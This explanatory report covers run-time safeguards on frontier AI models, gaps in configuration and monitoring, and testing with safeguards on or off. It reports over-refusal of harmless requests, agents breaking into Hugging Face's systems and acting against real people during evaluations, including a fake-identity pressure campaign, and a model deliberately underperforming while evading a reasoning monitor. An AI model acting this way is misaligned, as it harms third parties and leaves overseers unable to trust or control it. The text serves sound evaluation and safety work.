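An operator can lift suppression for legitimate work. OpenAI gives vetted security specialists access called Daybreak Blue. On a set of defensive tasks, the model Astra created a working demonstration of a software flaw in 2.4 percent of cases with ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. For authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 percent. Daybreak Blue still restricts the model, which fully completed only 3.5 percent of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. If OpenAI had removed the skill, it would have needed a separate model for these users.

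An operator can also make suppression stricter for particular users. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which OpenAI applies to accounts it considers higher risk. This resembles a password-locked model used for protection, because training puts two kinds of behaviour in the weights and the operator chooses between them.

Reversible controls are also quick to change. An operator can rewrite a system prompt or adjust a steering strength in minutes, but removing a subject from the training data requires retraining the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that the company deliberately made too cautious to release the model quickly. They triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic had reduced these false alarms three months later, according to its *System Card*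 (2026) for the 5.1 versions.

Lifting a run-time control leaves the model with its related knowledge intact, which is not true of the weight changes that best resist recovery. But suppression has drawbacks while it is on, including the side effects of steering. The nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with their biology safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3 percent of harmless requests, compared with 99 percent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

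### When a configuration leaves the control out

A run-time control can also fail without an attacker. The same model may run on a website, through an API and inside the company, and the control works only where someone has applied it.

For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. The difference appeared in both single messages and longer conversations. A company that builds a product on the API doesn't get this protection unless it writes similar instructions.

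OpenAI's monitoring has a comparable gap. The company checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, but it doesn't do this on one of its programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, some requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so OpenAI can examine them but can't connect them into a full record or automatically pause the conversation.

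In the most serious example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The evaluation ran without the safeguards OpenAI was using for customers at the time. OpenAI later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the incident.

OpenAI then simulated the situation with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none. Astra's result is reassuring because it reflects the model's own behaviour rather than the effect of safeguards, but it comes from only one simulated setting.

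### Testing with safeguards on and off

A test score obtained with a control in place measures the model and the control together, and it can differ greatly from the score of the model alone. Claude Fable 5, for example, has classifiers that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Cybersecurity tests of Fable 5 therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that the two score about the same. Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without those safeguards, scores far higher.

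Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats. Astra scored 63.3 percent, well below the experts' 80 percent, which OpenAI uses as a warning threshold. Counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct raised the score to 90 percent.

Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 withheld and 6 wrong. In its own tests, SecureBio instead leaves out the questions a model refuses, which here would give 38 ÷ 44, or 86 percent. OpenAI's method counts every withheld answer as correct, so it gives an upper bound. SecureBio's assumes that the model would have done as well on the withheld questions as on the rest. Both corrections put Astra above the threshold that its raw score missed.

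Such corrections work only when the tester can see that the model held something back. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When the prompt also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning flagged fewer than 11 percent of the questions it had deliberately missed. The same monitor flagged nearly all of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately missed. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that hid its underperformance. A tester therefore needs to know what is in the system prompt, because the answers may look like those of a less capable model.

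Another approach is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer prepares without the usual safeguards. OpenAI did this for its most demanding biology tests, and the two versions scored similarly. The helpful-only version scored 0.45 on predicting which viruses can enter which cells, compared with 0.42 for the ordinary one, and 0.35 on predicting how mutations change a protein, compared with 0.40. Refusals were evidently not hiding much ability on these tasks. The lower score on the second task also suggests that a helpful-only version is a slightly different model, so OpenAI sensibly reports the better of the two results.

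Developers now choose which configuration to test based on what they want to measure. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to measure the underlying capability and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public can use, and it states which one it used. It also gives outside testers a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. OpenAI runs its main safety tests without the safeguards, to check that the model behaves acceptably by itself, but leaves its protections for teenagers on when it tests how the model treats teenagers. It searches for jailbreaks in the model and safeguards together.

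These documents describe hosted models. For downloadable weights, a test with safeguards on has little value, and a test with them off is still incomplete because users can train the model further. OpenAI acknowledges that its capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do and that fine-tuning could bring out more.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests for underlying capability in the same way. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the models attacked a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. The results do show what capabilities the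 safeguards have to suppress, which a test of the public versions could not have established.

Testing without safeguards has its own dangers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which AISI gave agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, both common practice at the time. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The missing classifiers were only part of the cause. The task was also very hard, and in some runs misconfigured instructions made it seem impossible.

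AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute had resumed most of its evaluation work by October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each test. AISI could still run tests with chosen safeguards switched off, but it no longer relied on the model to stay within the task.
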